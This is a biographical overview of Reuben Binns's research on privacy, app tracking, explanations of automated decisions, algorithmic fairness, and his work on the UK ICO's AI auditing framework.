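# Reuben Binns: career and research from Southampton web science to Oxford human-centred computing

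## Doctoral research on openness and privacy at Southampton, 2011–2015

Reuben Binns has been Associate Professor of Human Centred Computing at the University of Oxford since October 2020, and works across computer science, law and philosophy. He did his doctorate at the University of Southampton from 2011 to 2015. He joined Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in October 2015 and held a fellowship at the UK's data protection regulator from 2018 to 2020. The University of Oxford's *Reuben Binns* page lists his main subjects as data protection, machine learning and "the regulation of and by technology".

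Binns's doctorate was in web science, the interdisciplinary study of the web as both a technical and a social system. It focused on personal data, which is information relating to an identifiable living person. European law places most duties on the data controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use such data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces these duties in the UK, along with freedom of information law. While Binns was a student, the Data Protection Act 1998 governed British controllers, and the EU was negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and remains in UK law in amended form. One GDPR duty is the data protection impact assessment, a documented review of the risks of a planned use of personal data. Binns's thesis mostly uses the older name, privacy impact assessment.

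Binns came to this research from philosophy. IAPP's *Reuben Binns*, a speaker page from an association of privacy professionals, lists a BA and an MSc from Cambridge. InfoconDB's *Reuben Binns*, an entry in a database of conference talks, lists a Cambridge master's in philosophy of science and technology and reports that he spent "an unhealthy amount of time" on the ethics of patents. At Southampton he belonged to the Web Science doctoral training centre and worked between the business and law faculty and the computer scientists.

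In his thesis, *Openness for Privacy*, Binns (2015) thanks four supervisors by first name only: Lisa, David, Micheál and Roksana. Southampton's repository entry lists Lisa Harris as thesis advisor. David is presumably David Millard, who co-wrote one of the thesis's three papers with Harris and Binns. Binns also thanks his colleagues at Ctrl-Shift, a consultancy where he worked during his doctorate. Ctrl-Shift published on the market for services that help people manage their own data. Binns cites that work in the thesis and defends such services, so his job there is relevant when assessing his argument.

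### What openness could do for privacy

In the foreword to his thesis, Binns describes growing up in awe of the web and expecting it to liberate knowledge and give people new kinds of agency. By the time he started the doctorate in 2011, he saw private platforms setting the terms and monitoring behaviour in ways nobody could inspect. He had "sipped the web evangelist's Kool Aid" and now wanted to "spit it back out and put on a tinfoil hat". In the thesis he tries to reconcile these two views by using the web's better practices, above all openness, to counter its worse ones.

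Binns's doctoral research asks what openness can do for privacy, though people usually assume that a society gains one at the expense of the other. Lawmakers had offered an answer since at least 1980, when the OECD issued its privacy guidelines. Organisations would publish what they do with personal data, and people would read it and choose accordingly. But people don't read these policies, and Binns cites an estimate that the average American internet user would need 244 hours a year to read the one for every site visited. Those who did read them would often find that competing services offer much the same terms, with no room to negotiate.

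Binns thinks lawmakers borrowed too limited an idea of openness. He traces a fuller one from the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom an open society lets anyone challenge its accepted truths, through the economist Friedrich Hayek to the free software movement of the 1980s. Users of free software can study and change the code, not just read a description of the program. Binns draws three features of openness from this history: it breaks up centralised decision-making, assumes that knowledge is scattered among many people, and lets as many of them as possible use and add to that knowledge.

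One critic Binns answers, Nathaniel Tkacz, argues that "open" gets its meaning only from whatever it opposes and that it closes down political argument. Binns replies that many good concepts, including health and peace, are defined negatively, but he concedes that an appeal to openness needs concrete proposals for a particular setting. He also accepts that openness may mainly help people who already have the skill and time to use it, and he offers no real solution to that problem.

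Binns proposed open data about what organisations do, open processing that people can inspect and alter, and regulation that opens an organisation's decisions to outsiders. With open data, he wanted to do for privacy practices what San Francisco had done for restaurant hygiene ratings. The city had long made restaurants display their ratings on their walls, where few diners compared them. In 2012 it released the ratings as a single dataset, and the review site Yelp put them next to its listings. Restaurants that Yelp had told about the change tended to do better at their next inspection than those it hadn't. Open data campaigners were working on related questions, and the Open Knowledge Foundation (2015) thanked Binns among the experts who had contributed to its project on open data and privacy.

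### The ICO's register

Britain already had something like the hygiene dataset. Under the 1998 Act, controllers had to tell the ICO why they used personal data, what kinds of people it concerned, what kinds of data they used and who was likely to receive it. The ICO compiled these notifications into a public register that few people consulted. It also supplied the whole register on request, and Binns recalls a package arriving by post from Wilmslow each month.

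Binns, Millard and Harris (2015), in *The Who, What and Why*, analysed three copies of the register, from September 2011, September 2012 and March 2013. In April 2013 the ICO changed the format and merged each controller's purposes into one entry, which made later copies unsuitable for this kind of analysis. Earlier researchers had read privacy policies by hand or used P3P, a voluntary web standard for machine-readable privacy policies. The largest P3P study that Binns found covered 14,720 websites. Because registration was compulsory, the register held an average of 358,558 controllers.

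That number grew by 6.5% over the eighteen months. The total number of purposes grew by 6.3%, and the average controller still listed about 3.7. So the growth came from more organisations registering, with no sign that each one was finding new uses for data. But the register doesn't record how much data is collected, so a firm that collected a thousand times more for the same purpose would look unchanged.

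Roughly 10% of controllers, or some 36,000, listed "trading / sharing in personal information" as a purpose. Of these entries, 10% included data on physical or mental health, 8% on racial or ethnic origin, 1.8% on sexual life and 0.7% on political opinions. Binns counted 134 organisations that reported sharing political opinions with credit reference agencies, and 226 that reported passing data about people's sexual lives to traders in personal data. Another 840 appeared to share data from health administration with such traders.

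The counts may not show what organisations actually did with data. Binns and his co-authors accept that some entries may be errors, and even correct entries were easy to misread because the form listed people, data and recipients for each purpose without linking them. For example, a firm might tick staff and customers, health and financial details, and a credit reference agency. It may hold health records only on its staff and send the agency only its customers' payment histories, yet its entry would look the same as that of a firm selling diagnoses. Controllers also had a reason to tick too much, since they risked a penalty for leaving out a practice but not for listing one they never carried out. The "trading / sharing" category covers a hospital helping researchers as well as a broker selling lists. The counts work best as leads for an investigator, and Binns suggests the ICO use them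 this way, by searching its own register for strange combinations and asking the organisations to explain them.

Over-ticking also weakens the paper's argument about consumer choice. The paper reports that 93% of UK financial service providers shared data with companies in the same group, against 24.4% of institutions in an American study, and concludes that British customers had little to choose between. That may be right, but firms that tick every box will look alike even if their practices differ. The conclusion also doesn't fit well with the paper's other figures. Among 98 retail banks, 52% listed credit reference agencies as recipients and 22% listed traders in personal data, which looks like a fair amount of variation.

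The most common recipient was the data subject, in 92% of cases. Binns attributes this to people's legal right to demand a copy of their own data, a right he later used as a research method.

### Profiles that people write themselves

A public register describes organisations in general and gives people no say over their own files. Binns turned to advertising to study ways of giving them that say. A behavioural profile infers a person's interests from what they have bought, searched for or looked at, usually without asking them, whereas a self-authored interest profile contains only what the person chooses to state. Several start-ups were offering people profiles they could control, and some promised money for them. One of these, Handshake, estimated that users could earn between £1,000 and £5,000 a year.

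Binns tested whether marketers would lose anything by the switch. He recruited 115 participants in two rounds, one before and one after the winter holiday. Half came through a platform for user studies and half through social and professional networks at his university. For the behavioural profile, participants listed five recent purchases, and Amazon's recommendation system returned products that similar customers had bought. For the self-authored profile, they typed five interests, such as "poetry" or "digital camera", and a simple keyword search found matching products in the same catalogue. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy each product, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

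When each type was labelled as such, behavioural recommendations got a mean rating of 2.14 and self-authored ones got 2.89 (p = 0.004, so a gap this size would rarely arise by chance if the two systems did equally well). The result is striking because the self-authored recommendations came from a crude keyword search and the behavioural ones from a leading retailer's system. Still, both means fall below the middle of the scale, people were reporting intentions rather than spending money, and the retailer's system had only five purchases to use instead of a customer's whole history, as it normally would.

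Binns also misrepresented the source of some recommendations to find out whether people were reacting to the products or to the explanation that came with them. The thesis describes this condition inconsistently. One results table gives a mean rating of 2.78 for purchase-based recommendations that participants believed came from their stated interests. By that description, only the explanation changed, and the rating rose from 2.14 to 2.78 (p = 0.004). But the passage describing the statistical test defines the condition as interest-based recommendations presented as purchase-based. If that is right, only the products changed, and the test does not directly measure the effect of the explanation.

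Binns also reports two different means for the reverse condition, 2.95 in one table and 2.79 in the other, so it is unclear whether it scored above or below the honest self-authored condition, at 2.89. The test found no significant difference between the two conditions (p = 0.69), but Binns had chosen the sample size to detect large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest one.

Binns draws two conclusions that conflict if the table describes the condition correctly. The first, that people like a recommendation less when they believe it comes from their past behaviour, depends on the table's description. The second is that self-authored profiles have an advantage mainly because of the products they lead to. But under the table's description, changing only the explanation closed 0.64 of the 0.75-point gap, so the products can't account for most of it. The comparison between the two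 honestly presented systems stands, but the claim about presentation lacks secure support until someone establishes which condition participants were actually in.

### Whether to sell one's own data

Self-authored profiles may benefit marketers without benefiting anyone else. Binns collected opinions from a forum discussion among 274 people on an online digital marketing course, and many were unimpressed. One remarked that £8 would not make up for being talked into buying things they didn't need. Another said being offered money made them want to withhold data they had been giving away for free.

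Some academic critics go further and see these services as another way of drawing people into the market's systems of classification. Binns replies that these critics conflate controlling a profile with selling it. A person who can edit a profile can dispute its categories, or keep their life as a consumer separate from the rest of their life. He found some support in the discomfort of participants who took the marketers' side and complained that people might claim to live in mansions. He points out that these participants judged a profile's accuracy by the marketer's purposes.

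Binns concedes much more to critics of the sale itself. Some trades are wrong even when both sides benefit. Buying a vote, for example, leaves buyer and seller better off in their own view but destroys the equal standing that democracy needs. Binns thinks selling personal data can be a weaker case of the same kind. Marketers want the data to find and exploit individual weaknesses, so people who sell it may give up a little of their power to decide for themselves. The trade also harms people who refuse it, because once most people disclose their data for a reward, insurers and employers may assume that anyone who doesn't has something to hide. Binns does not propose a ban, but he argues that there may be moral grounds to regulate such markets and that being paid does not, on balance, make people more powerful.

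A last worry is that a service managing someone's data might quietly start making their decisions for them, or steer them towards its commercial partners. Binns answers with the philosophical idea of the ideal observer. The service should recommend what its user would choose with better information and clearer reasoning, starting from that user's own values. This guards against paternalism but does less to prevent commercial steering, because a firm that earns commission can know exactly what its user would want and still recommend something else.

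### Making organisations regulate themselves

The European Commission meanwhile planned to abolish the duty to notify, which had produced the entries in the ICO's register. It considered the duty expensive and not always useful, and its draft GDPR partly replaced it with compulsory impact assessments for risky uses of data. Until then, these assessments had been voluntary for most organisations. Binns asks what sort of regulation a compulsory assessment is and whether it is likely to work.

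Meta-regulation, a term Binns takes from the legal scholar Christine Parker, is the regulation of self-regulation. The law requires a firm to work out its own rules for the risks it creates, holds the firm to them, and lets outsiders challenge them. This is an alternative to both detailed state rules and self-regulation alone. When the state writes detailed rules and punishes those who break them, firms tend to follow the letter of the rules and neglect their purpose, and the regulator has to understand the technology well enough to write sensible ones. Self-regulation alone does little about firms that are unwilling to regulate themselves.

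Broadly, under the drafts of 2012 to 2015, a controller planning a new use of data first checked whether it was likely to be high-risk, with the help of lists from the regulator. If it was, the controller described the processing, assessed the risks to people's rights and sought the views of the people affected or their representatives. It also chose its own safeguards, as the law did not dictate any particular one. If the assessment found high risks, the controller had to consult the regulator, which could ban the processing. The European Parliament wanted regular reviews afterwards to check whether controllers had kept their promises. A controller that skipped a required assessment could be fined up to €1 million or 2% of annual turnover, while one that had done an assessment could expect more lenient treatment for other breaches.

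To judge the prospects, Binns borrows a set of conditions from Sharon Gilad, who reviewed studies of meta-regulation in fields such as food safety, hazardous chemicals and finance. It tends to work when

- firms know more than the regulator about their own risks and put that knowledge to use;
- the regulator and outside groups can check what the firms come up with;
- the two sides trust each other, and politicians and the public give them room to experiment;
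- ordinary prescriptive rules stay in place underneath;
- the new habits reach the whole organisation, down to front-line staff.

The draft GDPR did well on firms' knowledge, since a company at the forefront of data science usually understands its systems better than any regulator. It also kept a layer of ordinary rules. But a regulator that knows less than the firm may struggle to tell a good safeguard from an ineffective one, and Binns, who would join the ICO in 2018, calls regulators' capacity for scrutiny uncertain. Trust was also low after a series of disputes between European authorities and large technology companies. On habits inside firms, he hoped that data protection officers, whom the GDPR would require some organisations to appoint, could communicate the results of an assessment up and down the hierarchy.

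Outside groups could make up for some of the regulator's weakness, and Binns counts their involvement among the scheme's strengths. The drafting history is less encouraging. The Commission's first text required controllers to consult data subjects. Parliament removed this requirement as a disproportionate burden, and the Council of the EU restored it with exceptions for commercial interests, public interests and security. It was also unclear whether controllers would have to publish their assessments, which is a problem because Binns presents the assessments as a form of openness. He concludes that the scheme could become successful meta-regulation, but that this is not guaranteed. He published a later version of the paper in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2017, as *Data protection impact assessments: a meta-regulatory approach*.

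## Postdoctoral research at Oxford on social machines, tracking and fairness, from 2015

Binns moved to Oxford's Department of Computer Science in October 2015 to work on the research project SOCIAM (The Theory and Practice of Social Machines). A social machine is a system in which people and computers carry out a task together over the web. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded the project, and the universities of Oxford, Southampton and Edinburgh took part.

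Binns had already studied a social machine as a doctoral student: "Terms of Service; Didn't Read", a site that publishes volunteers' ratings of websites' legal terms. Few people have time to read the terms of every site they use, but volunteers can divide the reading if they share what they find with each other. Binns and David Matthews wrote about how this information flows between volunteers in a 2014 paper, which the University of Oxford lists as *Community structure for efficient information flow in 'ToS; DR'*.

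At Oxford, Binns's most regular co-authors were the computer scientists Nigel Shadbolt and Max Van Kleek, who also worked with him on later projects. The three published an article on the rise of social machines in 2016, but most of Binns's research was on other topics. His SOCIAM profile describes research on third-party tracking and on transparency, fairness and accountability in profiling and machine learning.

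### Counting trackers in almost a million apps

In third-party tracking, a company other than the one that runs a site or app collects data about its users. A developer who wants advertising income or usage statistics typically adds another company's ready-made code to an app. If thousands of apps contain the same code, that company can link what one person does in all of them. Web browsers let people block trackers, but in 2018 no major phone operating system let them do so in apps.

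In *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem* (2018), Binns, Lyngs and colleagues measured how common such tracking was on Google Play, the main Android app store. Their software entered short strings of characters into the store's search box, collected the suggested search terms, and downloaded the apps those searches returned. They gathered 959,426 free apps this way, compared with 14,599 in the largest earlier study of app tracking they knew of.

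A program unpacked each app without running it, searched its code for web addresses and compared these with a list of domains that earlier research had linked to tracking companies. The list also recorded who owned each company. An address belonging to Flurry, for example, counted towards Yahoo, which belonged to Oath, which belonged to Verizon.

The median app contained ten tracker addresses belonging to five companies, and 90.4% of apps contained at least one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, appeared in 88.4% of apps, Facebook in 42.6%, Twitter in 33.9%, Verizon in 26.3%, Microsoft in 22.8% and Amazon in 17.9%. The next company, Unity, appeared in only 5.8%. News apps and children's apps had the most trackers, with a median of seven companies each, even though European law gives children extra protection. Binns and colleagues suggested that privacy regulators, who had tended to check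 popular apps and their policies, might do better to investigate the biggest trackers.

An address in an app's code shows that the app could contact a company, but not whether it does or what it sends. Some addresses also have other uses. Most of Amazon's share comes from Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing, and a link to a Facebook page is enough to put a Facebook address in the code. The percentages therefore show which companies could have collected data, and probably overstate how many apps sent them any.

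### What changed after the GDPR

Later studies by the same group, with Konrad Kollnig as lead author, looked at what apps send and whether new rules made a difference. In *A Fait Accompli?*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of Android apps and ran each of the 1,201 working ones for 15 seconds without touching the screen. In that time, 71.3% of the apps contacted a known tracker, 58.6% contacted Alphabet and 8.2% contacted Facebook. The last two figures are far below the companies' shares in the earlier search of app code, partly because a 15-second test misses any tracking that starts later. The Alphabet figure is also probably too low because Android appeared to bundle some apps' data and send it to Google afterwards.

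EU and UK law generally requires consent before such tracking starts, but only 9.9% of the apps asked for it. Most of these offered only an "accept" button or closed when the user refused. Just 42 apps (3.5%) let people refuse and continue using them. Refusing made little difference even in these apps, which contacted an average of 5.2 tracker addresses before the user answered, 7.5 after a refusal and 8.1 after consent. In 37 of the 42, the choice covered only personalised advertising.

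The developers may not deserve all the blame. Kollnig and colleagues examined 13 common tracking tools and found instructions to get users' consent somewhere in the documentation of 11. Only three had any mention of consent in the step-by-step guide that a busy developer would follow.

In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2018 study on 1,000,750 apps from early 2020 to see whether the GDPR had reduced tracking. They also recounted the trackers in the 2017 apps using a longer list, so their figures for that year differ slightly from the original ones. The median app had code from five tracking companies in both years. The share of apps with no tracker fell from 11.6% to 8.6%. Alphabet was present in 89.5% of apps, up from 86.0%, and Facebook in 37.9%, down from 43.1%.

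They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for ordinary markets. It adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

On the concentration index, a monopoly scores 1 and a hundred equal companies score 0.01. A tracker's share is the percentage of apps that contain it, divided by the sum of those percentages for all trackers. The index rose only slightly, from 0.112 to 0.115, and stayed just above 0.1, the level at which EU regulators see possible concentration. When Kollnig and colleagues gave more weight to apps with more installations, the index was 0.071 in 2017 and 0.067 in 2020, so the market looks less concentrated by users than by apps.

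The index is also a poor measure of how much one company can see. With a total of 0.115, no company's share can exceed about 34%, because 0.34 squared is about 0.116, yet Alphabet had trackers in nearly nine apps out of ten. Its share is much smaller than its reach because the same apps contain many other trackers.

The GDPR may still have had an effect, since tracking might have grown faster without it. Developers also hadn't updated about a quarter of the 2020 apps since the law took effect in May 2018, so those apps could hardly reflect it.

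Apple's rules had a clearer effect on tracking through its advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same user in different apps. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), which Binns co-wrote, compared versions of 1,685 apps from before and after the change. On a phone that allowed tracking, 26% of the old versions sent out the identifier, while none of the new versions did on a phone set to refuse tracking.

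But the average number of tracking libraries per app fell only from 3.7 to 3.6, and nine apps got a shared identifier from the servers of Umeng, an Alibaba subsidiary, by a method that breaks Apple's rules. Kollnig and colleagues also found it worrying that one company seemed to have changed app privacy more than years of work by regulators had.

### Does the style of an explanation matter?

Companies use profiles to make decisions about people as well as to choose adverts. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it doesn't say what an explanation should look like. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four styles based on proposals by computer scientists and lawyers:

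- An input influence explanation lists the factors in a decision and how strongly each one counted for or against the person.
- A sensitivity explanation says how much a factor would have to change to alter the decision, such as £2,000 more income for a loan.
- A case-based explanation describes the most similar person in the data from which the model learned.
- A demographic explanation gives statistics for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

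The researchers wrote fictional cases about loans, promotions at work, car insurance, overbooked flights and bank accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every case ended badly for the person involved. In one, a 35-year-old driver called Sarah fails to get the cheapest insurance, although her only accident was not her fault. The case-based explanation she receives describes Claire, a driver with a similar record who had an accident the following year. Participants used a five-point scale to rate whether they understood the process, whether it was fair and used appropriate factors, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

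First, 19 people each talked through 15 cases in a lab. Many disliked the idea of judging someone by statistics, and the paper's title quotes one of them. Others accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation told the person what to do differently. One said the system had done the right thing with a loan applicant: "reject him, but give him alternatives". Nearly everyone thought the airline cases were unfair, so the researchers dropped them from the online experiments that followed.

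In the first of these experiments, 325 people each saw a single style throughout, or no explanation. Style made little difference. The only significant effects were on whether the factors seemed appropriate (p = 0.001) and, for loans alone, on whether the process seemed fair (p = 0.046). The second could easily be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

In the other experiment, 65 people saw all four styles, each explaining why a different lender or insurer had refused the same person. Here style did affect whether people thought the process was fair and the factors appropriate, in both settings. In the loan cases, it also affected whether they thought the outcome was deserved. Case-based explanations did worst, particularly compared with sensitivity explanations.

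Binns and colleagues suggest that people get used to an explanation style when they see no other, and notice its faults only when they can compare it with an alternative. If so, the first experiment is the better guide to most real decisions, since someone refused a loan usually gets only one explanation. But the participants were judging invented people and had nothing at stake. The explanations also didn't come from working models, and they differed in length as well as style.

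The ratings also can't show whether a decision was fair. The researchers warn that a style of explanation could raise ratings by exploiting people's biases.

### What makes an algorithm unfair?

Computer scientists had proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which a model can satisfy together only in rare cases. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) drew on political philosophy to help choose between these definitions.

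He first asks what makes discrimination wrong. Some philosophers think it is wrong because the person deciding feels contempt for a group or prefers another. Software has no such feelings, so on this view an algorithm can't itself discriminate. Its designers still can, if they deliberately build in a bias or negligently ignore one, and a model trained on prejudiced human decisions may inherit the fault.

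Other philosophers say that discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. An employer who rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average punishes that applicant for what other smokers do. This objection would apply to nearly all machine learning, which gives the same answer to any two people with the same recorded features. But it may be too broad, because an employer who set a productivity test instead would still be generalising from people's test scores to how they work. The problem may instead be that some generalisations are too crude.

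Neither account settles when an algorithm is unfair, so Binns looks to egalitarianism, the view that people are in some basic sense equal and that certain inequalities need correcting. Egalitarians disagree about whether to equalise welfare, resources, people's ability to do things they value, political standing or something else. The answer may also vary with the setting. Most people accept a test for a job but not for a vote, because they think the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent or effort. Similarly, equal opportunity might be enough in hiring, while airport security might need to search every group at the same rate, even if the groups pose different risks, so that none feels singled out.

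Another dispute concerns choice and luck. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that come from people's free choices and want to correct those that come from bad luck. Binns applies this to COMPAS, an American system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It didn't use race, but it used facts such as crime in a person's family or neighbourhood, which people mostly don't choose. People may also deserve protection from the results of choices they did make. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out that someone who gives up paid work to care for a relative has chosen to be poorer, and most of us don't think that person should bear the whole cost.

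### An example from lending

Suppose a bank gets 100 loan applications from each of two groups and uses a model to decide which to approve.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 8 |
| Total approved | 45 | 24 |

The model has the same error rates in both groups. It wrongly refuses 20% of those who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would default. But it approves 45% of group A and only 24% of group B.

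To equalise approvals at 45%, the bank would have to accept 21 more people from group B. Only four of those it refused would repay, so at least 17 of the 21 would default. The bank would then be wrongly approving at least 31% of group B's defaulters, against 10% of group A's.

A better model wouldn't remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of repayers whom the model approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is then tp + f(1 − p). If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is

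(t − f) × (p_A − p_B),

which here is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals f, in which case the model is useless because it approves defaulters as readily as repayers.

The bank can't decide from the algebra which kind of equality to give up, but it can use philosophy to work out what it needs to know, starting with why group B repays less often. A luck egalitarian has a reason to narrow the gap in approvals if the cause is bad luck or past injustice, but that reason doesn't apply if the cause is free choice. The bank should also ask what it is trying to equalise. A loan is a resource, but someone who can't repay it may end up worse off, so equal approvals could leave group B with more loans and less welfare.

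How the data was produced also matters. In a later version of the lending case, Binns imagines clerks who gave men more time to repay than women. The bank's records would then overstate men's reliability relative to women's. Equal error rates would hide the problem, because they are calculated as if those records were accurate.

Binns concedes that a bank will rarely have the data to answer such questions. A credit file doesn't usually show whether someone missed a payment through carelessness or because a child was ill.

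### Ideal theory and a disputed conflict

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) raised a serious objection to this whole line of research in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. Political philosophers call a theory ideal if it first works out the principles of a just world. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that fairness metrics do something similar, because they measure how far reality departs from the equalities we might expect in a fair world, and that the metrics share ideal theory's weaknesses. The bank in the example could equalise its approvals and look fairer without changing whatever makes repayment harder for group B.

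They were criticising the field, not Binns in particular, and part of their criticism does not apply to his 2017 paper. In it, he says that philosophy has to be combined with history, sociology and economics, because whether an inequality is unfair can depend on how it arose.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) goes further in this direction, though it wasn't a reply to Fazelpour and Lipton. The paper came out at a conference in January 2020, during Binns's fellowship at the ICO. In it, Binns challenges a common belief that group fairness conflicts with individual fairness. Group fairness compares statistics such as approval rates, while individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results. Suppose an employer adjusts its model so that more women get interviews, and a man then complains that women with similar qualifications got interviews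 ahead of him. Individual fairness seems to support his complaint.

Binns replies that someone first has to decide who counts as similar. If a college believes that discrimination lowers one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a score of 1500 from that group as equivalent to 1600 from another. This is still individual fairness, but it corrects for a group's disadvantage. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices can use a group measure that doesn't correct for the gap, such as equal calibration, which requires that in every group, 70% of the students given a 70% chance of graduating do graduate. On this view, people disagree mainly about what caused the gap.

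This argument about the two families of measures is persuasive, but it largely shifts the conflict to the question of how much of the gap comes from injustice, which the college still has to decide. Binns mostly works through the two extremes, where injustice explains nearly all of the gap or almost none. Real cases will usually fall in between, and he gives no method for estimating where. He also says that a belief in structural injustice could justify equal error rates, which is doubtful when, as in the lending case, the same injustice has distorted the records used to define an error.

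Binns admits that these judgements are hard and that people may rightly question a bank's or a college's authority to make them. He accepts that in some cases the only good option may be not to use machine learning. This could also be true for anyone who wants a decision based on their particular circumstances, since even an "individually fair" model treats everyone with the same recorded features alike.

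## Fellowship in artificial intelligence at the Information Commissioner's Office, 2018–2020

The ICO appointed Binns as its first Postdoctoral Research Fellow in AI in 2018, for a two-year term. According to ITPro's *ICO appoints in-house expert to investigate AI effect on data privacy*, his main task was to develop a framework for auditing algorithms, which means systematically examining what automated systems do and whom they affect. He would also research how organisations, including the ICO, could use machine learning. He held the fellowship alongside his Oxford post. *The ICO's AI auditing framework*, a University of Oxford listing for a 2020 talk on the ICO's draft guidance, describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford but refers to the ICO as "we".

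Binns later described the daily work in *Working for a regulator like the ICO*, published by Manchester Digital, a trade body for technology firms. When an organisation's impact assessment referred to a technical report on an AI system, he read the report and briefed colleagues on the risks and whether the proposed safeguards were adequate. He also ran workshops where data protection officers and software engineers looked for ways to build legal protections into automated decision-making. Much of the effort went into getting lawyers and technologists to agree on something feasible.

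Colleagues also asked him about unusual technologies. To understand some of these, he had to return to parts of computer science that he had learned in theory but rarely seen in use. He and his colleagues then had to work out how basic legal concepts, such as personal data and the data controller, applied to the technology, and ICO caseworkers relied on their conclusions.

### The auditing framework

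In *A call for participation*, published in March 2019, the ICO executive director Simon McDougall announced that Binns would head the team developing the framework. McDougall invited comments from organisations of all kinds and expected a consultation paper by January 2020 and a final version by spring.

A week later, Binns and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser at the ICO, outlined the plan in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One component of the framework would cover the governance an organisation needs in order to comply with data protection law, and the other would cover the particular risks of AI. The ICO published its thinking in a series of blog posts, released a full draft in February 2020 and issued the final *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* later that year.

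The ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020) has four parts. The first covers accountability. An organisation is responsible for the AI systems it uses and has to assess their risks to people. If it can't reduce those risks enough, it may have to abandon the project. The second covers lawfulness, accuracy and discrimination. The organisation needs a legal basis for using the data, and has to measure how well the system performs and deal with any discrimination. Good overall performance isn't enough, since a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong much more often about a small group.

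The third part covers security and data minimisation, the duty to use no more personal data than the purpose requires. This duty is awkward for machine learning developers, who usually want as much data as possible. The last part covers individual rights, such as getting a copy of one's data or challenging an automated decision. These rights apply wherever a system uses personal data, so an organisation must consider its training data as well as its final decisions.

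In the current version's introduction, *About this guidance*, the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring a "should" if they comply with the law in another way. The ICO's auditors work from the guidance, and their methods include interviews, on-site tests and sometimes recovering an AI system for analysis. The guidance covers only data protection law, so a recruitment system could comply fully with the guidance and still breach the Equality Act.

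It is hard to say how much of the guidance Binns wrote. He and Gallo signed at least three of the blog posts, but the ICO issued the guidance in its own name. Binns calls the framework his main project and says it depended on many colleagues. The ICO also revised the guidance in March 2023, after he had left, to clarify what fairness requires.

In late 2026 the guidance is still available but under review, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law behind it. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

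Regulations in force since May 2026 also require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the code in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account where relevant, which gives it more legal weight than the existing guidance. In the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator still described its new AI guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November.

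### Human review of automated decisions

Binns worked on the framework's problem of token human involvement in automated decisions both as a regulator and as a philosopher. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. During the fellowship, it allowed these decisions only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Safeguards included the rights to ask for human intervention, give one's point of view and contest the decision. These rules did not apply if the system only advised a human decision-maker, so organisations had a reason to put an employee at the end of the process and call the system advisory.

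In *Automated Decision Making*, an April 2019 post, Binns and Gallo explain why this doesn't get around the rule. If a bank clerk confirms every recommendation without opening the file, each applicant gets the same result as if the clerk weren't there, so the system has in effect made the decision. A reviewer's involvement counts only if they actively check the recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to overrule it.

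Binns and Gallo identify two further risks in complex systems. One is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output over their own judgement. The other is a lack of interpretability. If reviewers can't tell how the system reached its recommendation, they have little basis for disagreeing with it. So even a conscientious clerk with full authority may approve the system's recommendations without meaningfully reviewing them.

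In *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, from August 2019, Binns and Gallo warn organisations that many challenges to fully automated decisions could be valid. The person affected may have circumstances that hardly appear in the training data, or the designers may have made a questionable choice, such as grouping everyone aged 20 to 39 together when narrower age bands would have given some of them very different predictions.

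A system that is too complex to explain may also be too complex to contest, because someone turned down by a model with hundreds of inputs won't know which one to object to. Binns and Gallo say organisations should record every decision, any challenge to it and whether the decision changed. They say an organisation should fix the system if challenges regularly succeed, and suspend it if necessary when mistakes are serious or frequent.

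While these posts explain how to review a decision, Binns considers why a person should be involved at all in *Human Judgement in Algorithmic Loops*. Oxford's records date the paper to September 2019, and *Regulation & Governance* published it in 2022. In the journal version, Binns says that arguments for human involvement often rely on an idea of individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice.

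Suppose a borrower missed three payments because another bank had wrongly frozen her account. A person can listen to her explanation and decide that it excuses her, even if the lender's records contain nothing similar. Machine learning can't do this, because it generalises from earlier cases, however much data it has about an applicant.

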